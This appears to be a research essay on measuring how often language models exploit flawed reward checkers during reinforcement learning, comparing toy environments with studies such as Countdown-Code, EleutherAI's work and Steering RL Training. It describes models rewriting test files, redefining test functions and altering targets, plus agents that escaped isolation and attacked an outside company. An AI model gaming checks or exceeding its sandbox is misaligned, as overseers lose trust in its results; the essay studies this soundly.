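At the first checkpoint, the estimate based on chosen opening words gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion. Plain sampling of around 10,000 answers gave about 3 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher. The first estimate was too low because the opening words all led towards deliberate cheating, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the checker wrongly accepted. In a training run of 50,000 attempts, we would expect practically no exploits at the low estimate and about 15 at the sampled rate. A toy with a rare deliberate exploit and a more common accidental one would have exposed the fault with little compute.

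### How often the pretrained model tries the exploit

When counting exploits in a toy environment, the experimenter chooses how to weight each solution. Language model training starts from a pretrained model, which already produces some answers far more often than others. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries, so the important number early in training is how often the model samples the exploit.

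GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in several of these studies, makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a simple case with one correct and one incorrect response, in which the model doesn't change at all until some group contains both. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the group has G attempts, the chance of this is

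1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

or about G × p when p is tiny. The problem isn't specific to GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when the model's rewards on it barely vary, even if much higher rewards are possible.

If a model samples an exploit once in a million attempts, ten million attempts give about ten rewarded examples. A run of 200 steps with 256 attempts each makes only 51,200 attempts, so it has a 95% chance of never sampling the exploit.

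The effect of a rewarded exploit also depends on the other attempts in its group. If a grader passes or fails each answer, and an exploit is the only success in a group of 16, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also pass, its advantage falls to about 0.9, and each honest attempt gets the same advantage. This may be why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and why *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that including easier problems in training can reduce it.

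Earlier training can change how often a model samples exploits without changing which exploits exist. In *Countdown-Code*, a model plays the Countdown number game but can also edit the file that checks its answer. Only two of eight standard models learned to hack when reinforcement learning came first. The experimenters then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. After that, reinforcement learning led two of them to hack in most attempts, although one model of similar size still hardly hacked. The puzzle and its loophole stayed the same throughout, so a count of possible exploits would have too.

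Rarer exploits took longer to learn when Prime Intellect rewarded its model for using one particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. The company concludes that no exploit with a nonzero starting rate is rare enough to be safe, but the lowest starting rate in its evidence is about one in 600. At 128 stories a step, that rate gives one rewarded story about every five steps. An exploit that started at one in a million would be rewarded about once every 7,800 steps.

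### Two attempts to make Qwen 3 models hack

Two reports on reinforcement learning with Qwen 3 models reached very different results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. A flawed checker accepts one kind of exploit, while a secure checker tests whether the code works. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

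*Steering RL Training* (2025) is a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking. The one loophole in its coding environment lets a model replace the function that runs the tests by defining another with the same name. The prompt mentions the function's name but not the loophole. Without intervention, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. On evaluation problems, where the function had a randomly chosen name, these trained models still hacked 79% of the time.

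| | EleutherAI | *Steering RL Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly 8 and 14 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Exploits | 26 kinds, each with its own flawed checker | One, available on every problem |
| Clue in the prompt | A hint written as a specification, log or error message | The name of the test function |
| Hacks or attempted hacks before training | No figure for these models | 0.09% |
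| Result without instructions to hack | Very slow learning, if any | Hacking took over in about 80 to 100 steps |

Model size doesn't explain the difference in any simple way, since the smaller model hacked more. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. To check, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

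If learning one exploit does little to make a model use others, it matters a great deal whether all the problems share the same exploit. With a starting rate of 0.09% and 256 attempts a step, the benchmark's model would try the loophole about once every four steps, and each success would reinforce a trick that works on every problem. If the same attempts were split evenly among 26 exploits, each with that starting rate, each exploit would come up about once every 110 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because the real starting rates may differ and some of EleutherAI's exploits are much harder to find. The two environments also differed in their prompts and training settings, so we can't tell from the reports how much of the gap comes from sharing the loophole.

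Other results make it unlikely that the model family alone decides the outcome. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute taught models about three hacks by fine-tuning them on documents describing them. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the larger GPT-OSS model reliably learned to hack across a varied set of coding environments.

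Telling a model to look for hacks doesn't change which answers the checker accepts. Counting those answers would therefore give the same exploit fraction for EleutherAI's prompted and unprompted runs, even though the instruction greatly changed what the models learned.

### A tiny product can be easy to reach

Exploit fractions can shrink very quickly when tasks are combined. Suppose an agent has to handle 20 separate copies of the four-cell corridor and makes its choices independently in each. The share of policies that exploit all 20 is

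0.375²⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

so guess and check would need about 330 million draws to find one. But if the proxy reward is the total over all the corridors, the search that changes one action at a time can improve each corridor separately. It needs at most two changes per corridor, or 40 in all, and it ends up exploiting every corridor from any starting policy. The reach rate is 100% even though the exploit fraction is three in a billion.

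The product is a better guide when the agent gets no partial credit. If the reward were zero unless the agent looped in all 20 corridors, no single change to most starting policies would raise the reward, so the search would stop immediately.

The small number also depends on counting only policies that exploit every corridor. If we count policies that exploit at least one, the fraction is 1 − 0.625²⁰, or 99.99%. This definition may be more useful for an agent that handles many tasks, since a single exploited task can cause trouble.

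Language models use the same weights for every task, so their choices on different tasks aren't independent. If the corridor agent had to use the same four choices in all 20 copies, the exploit fraction would stay at 37.5%. Deng and colleagues studied the same test-function loophole as *Steering RL Training* and found that reinforcing a hack on one problem could make hacking more likely on others. Multiplying the separate rates is then even less reliable.

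The same applies to an exploit with several steps. Suppose a model must find the test file, edit it and then submit a wrong answer, and at first it takes each step with probability 1%. If the steps are independent, the whole exploit has a probability of one in a million. But finding and editing files are also useful for honest work. If ordinary training raises the probability of each of those two steps to 50%, the probability of the exploit rises to one in 400 before the model has ever been rewarded for it.

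### Actions that nobody listed

An exact count requires a complete list of what the agent can do. The corridor has two actions, and the experimenter's program computes the effect of each in every cell. The count omits any behaviour outside that list.

Nobody can write such a list for an agent that runs commands on a computer, because a command's effect depends on the software and on any other machines the computer can reach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, during an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another and attacked an outside company.

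Even small coding environments can contain exploits that the experimenter didn't plan. Some of the hacks EleutherAI recorded were buggy attempts at a real solution that the flawed checker accepted. In *Countdown-Code*, one trained model hacked by rewriting the test, while another changed the target number to one it could reach. Someone who counted only rewritten tests would have found no exploits in the second model.

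We can't treat the toy fraction as a lower bound either. New actions can add intended solutions and plain failures as well as exploits, so the fraction may rise or fall.

### The case for toy measurements

People who defend toy measurements mostly argue that toys show how hacking works, not that the percentages carry over to other settings. *Countdown-Code* argues that ordinary maths problems have an exact true reward but hardly any loopholes, while realistic coding environments have loopholes but a true reward that is hard to judge. A small environment can have both a loophole and an exact true reward, which lets an experimenter trace hacking to a particular training decision. Small experiments are also quick and cheap to repeat. Prime Intellect says one of its runs took 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

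Some patterns found in toy environments also appear in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text tasks. Even without further training, language models earned a high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning widened this gap because the model settled on a strategy that already earned reward before it discovered safer ones. The corridor search gets stuck on a loop similarly when the goal bonus is 6. In *Countdown-Code*, hacking learned on number puzzles also carried over to ordinary programming problems.

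The best numerical evidence comes from Deng and colleagues. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a model with 4 billion. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of the larger model to predict five others. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time in total, and one run of the larger model took about 49.

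This is a good argument for small experiments, but not for applying a toy exploit fraction to language models. The two models came from the same family and trained on the same problems with the same loophole. Deng and colleagues also sampled the larger model 1,024 times on each problem before making their predictions, so they had measured how often it tried the exploit, which a count of gridworld policies doesn't show.

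Golechha and colleagues compare this kind of research to biologists' use of model organisms, but note that biologists can check a result from a mouse against a human, while safety researchers want to learn about models that don't exist yet. They therefore recommend building test models in a way that resembles how a dangerous model might plausibly arise. By that standard, a small language model is better than a corridor for studying training, though a corridor is useful for testing the logic of an argument.

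### What a report of an exploit fraction must state

- Both thresholds, and the rule for borderline cases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an answer as a hack if its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its true reward is below 0.1, so an answer with a true reward of 0.5 isn't one. In *Steering RL Training*, 14% of the trained models' answers were correct but also defined their own test function. The benchmark leaves these out of its 79%. Deng and colleagues would include those with a defective test function, which could raise the figure to as much as 93%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the dependence on one choice by fixing 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and using the starting point of hacking on which most of them agree.

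- The measure. For a toy, this means what the experimenter counted and how much weight each solution had, including the input encoding and the distribution of any random weights. For a language model, it means the exact model, the prompt and the way it chooses words. One *Countdown-Code* model hacked in 96% of attempts when it always chose the likeliest next word, but in 85% when it sampled words at random according to their probabilities.

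- The sample size and the number of exploits found, with an interval. Prime Intellect's starting rates all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that the 0.16% for "Tuesday" came from a single story. The 95% interval for one in 640 runs from about 0.004% to 0.87%.

- The estimator check. The report should show the estimate next to an exact count for a space small enough to enumerate, along with the largest error. If no exact count is possible, the experimenter can compare the estimator with plain sampling on exploits common enough to find that way, as EleutherAI did.

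- The reach rate, with the training method, the number of steps, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding that a run has ended in an exploit. *Steering RL Training* says a run has hacked once hacks outnumber correct solutions in a step, while Deng and colleagues mark the point where they make up half of all attempts. The benchmark repeated each set-up three times, and even three hacked runs out of three are compatible with a true reach rate as low as 29%. Results for individual runs are also more informative than an average, because most of the benchmark's runs with interventions ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a report should say whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

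For the corridor, a complete entry could read: "The corridor has four cells, and each episode starts in cell 1 and lasts 12 steps. An exploit has a proxy return of at least 4 and a true return below 1. Each deterministic policy has equal weight. We enumerated all 16 policies and found 6 exploits and 2 intended solutions, so the exploit fraction is 37.5% and the conditional exploit share is 75%. We used no estimator, and a hand count gives the same totals. From each of the 16 policies, we repeatedly made the single-action change that most increased the proxy return until no change increased it, and every run ended in an exploit."
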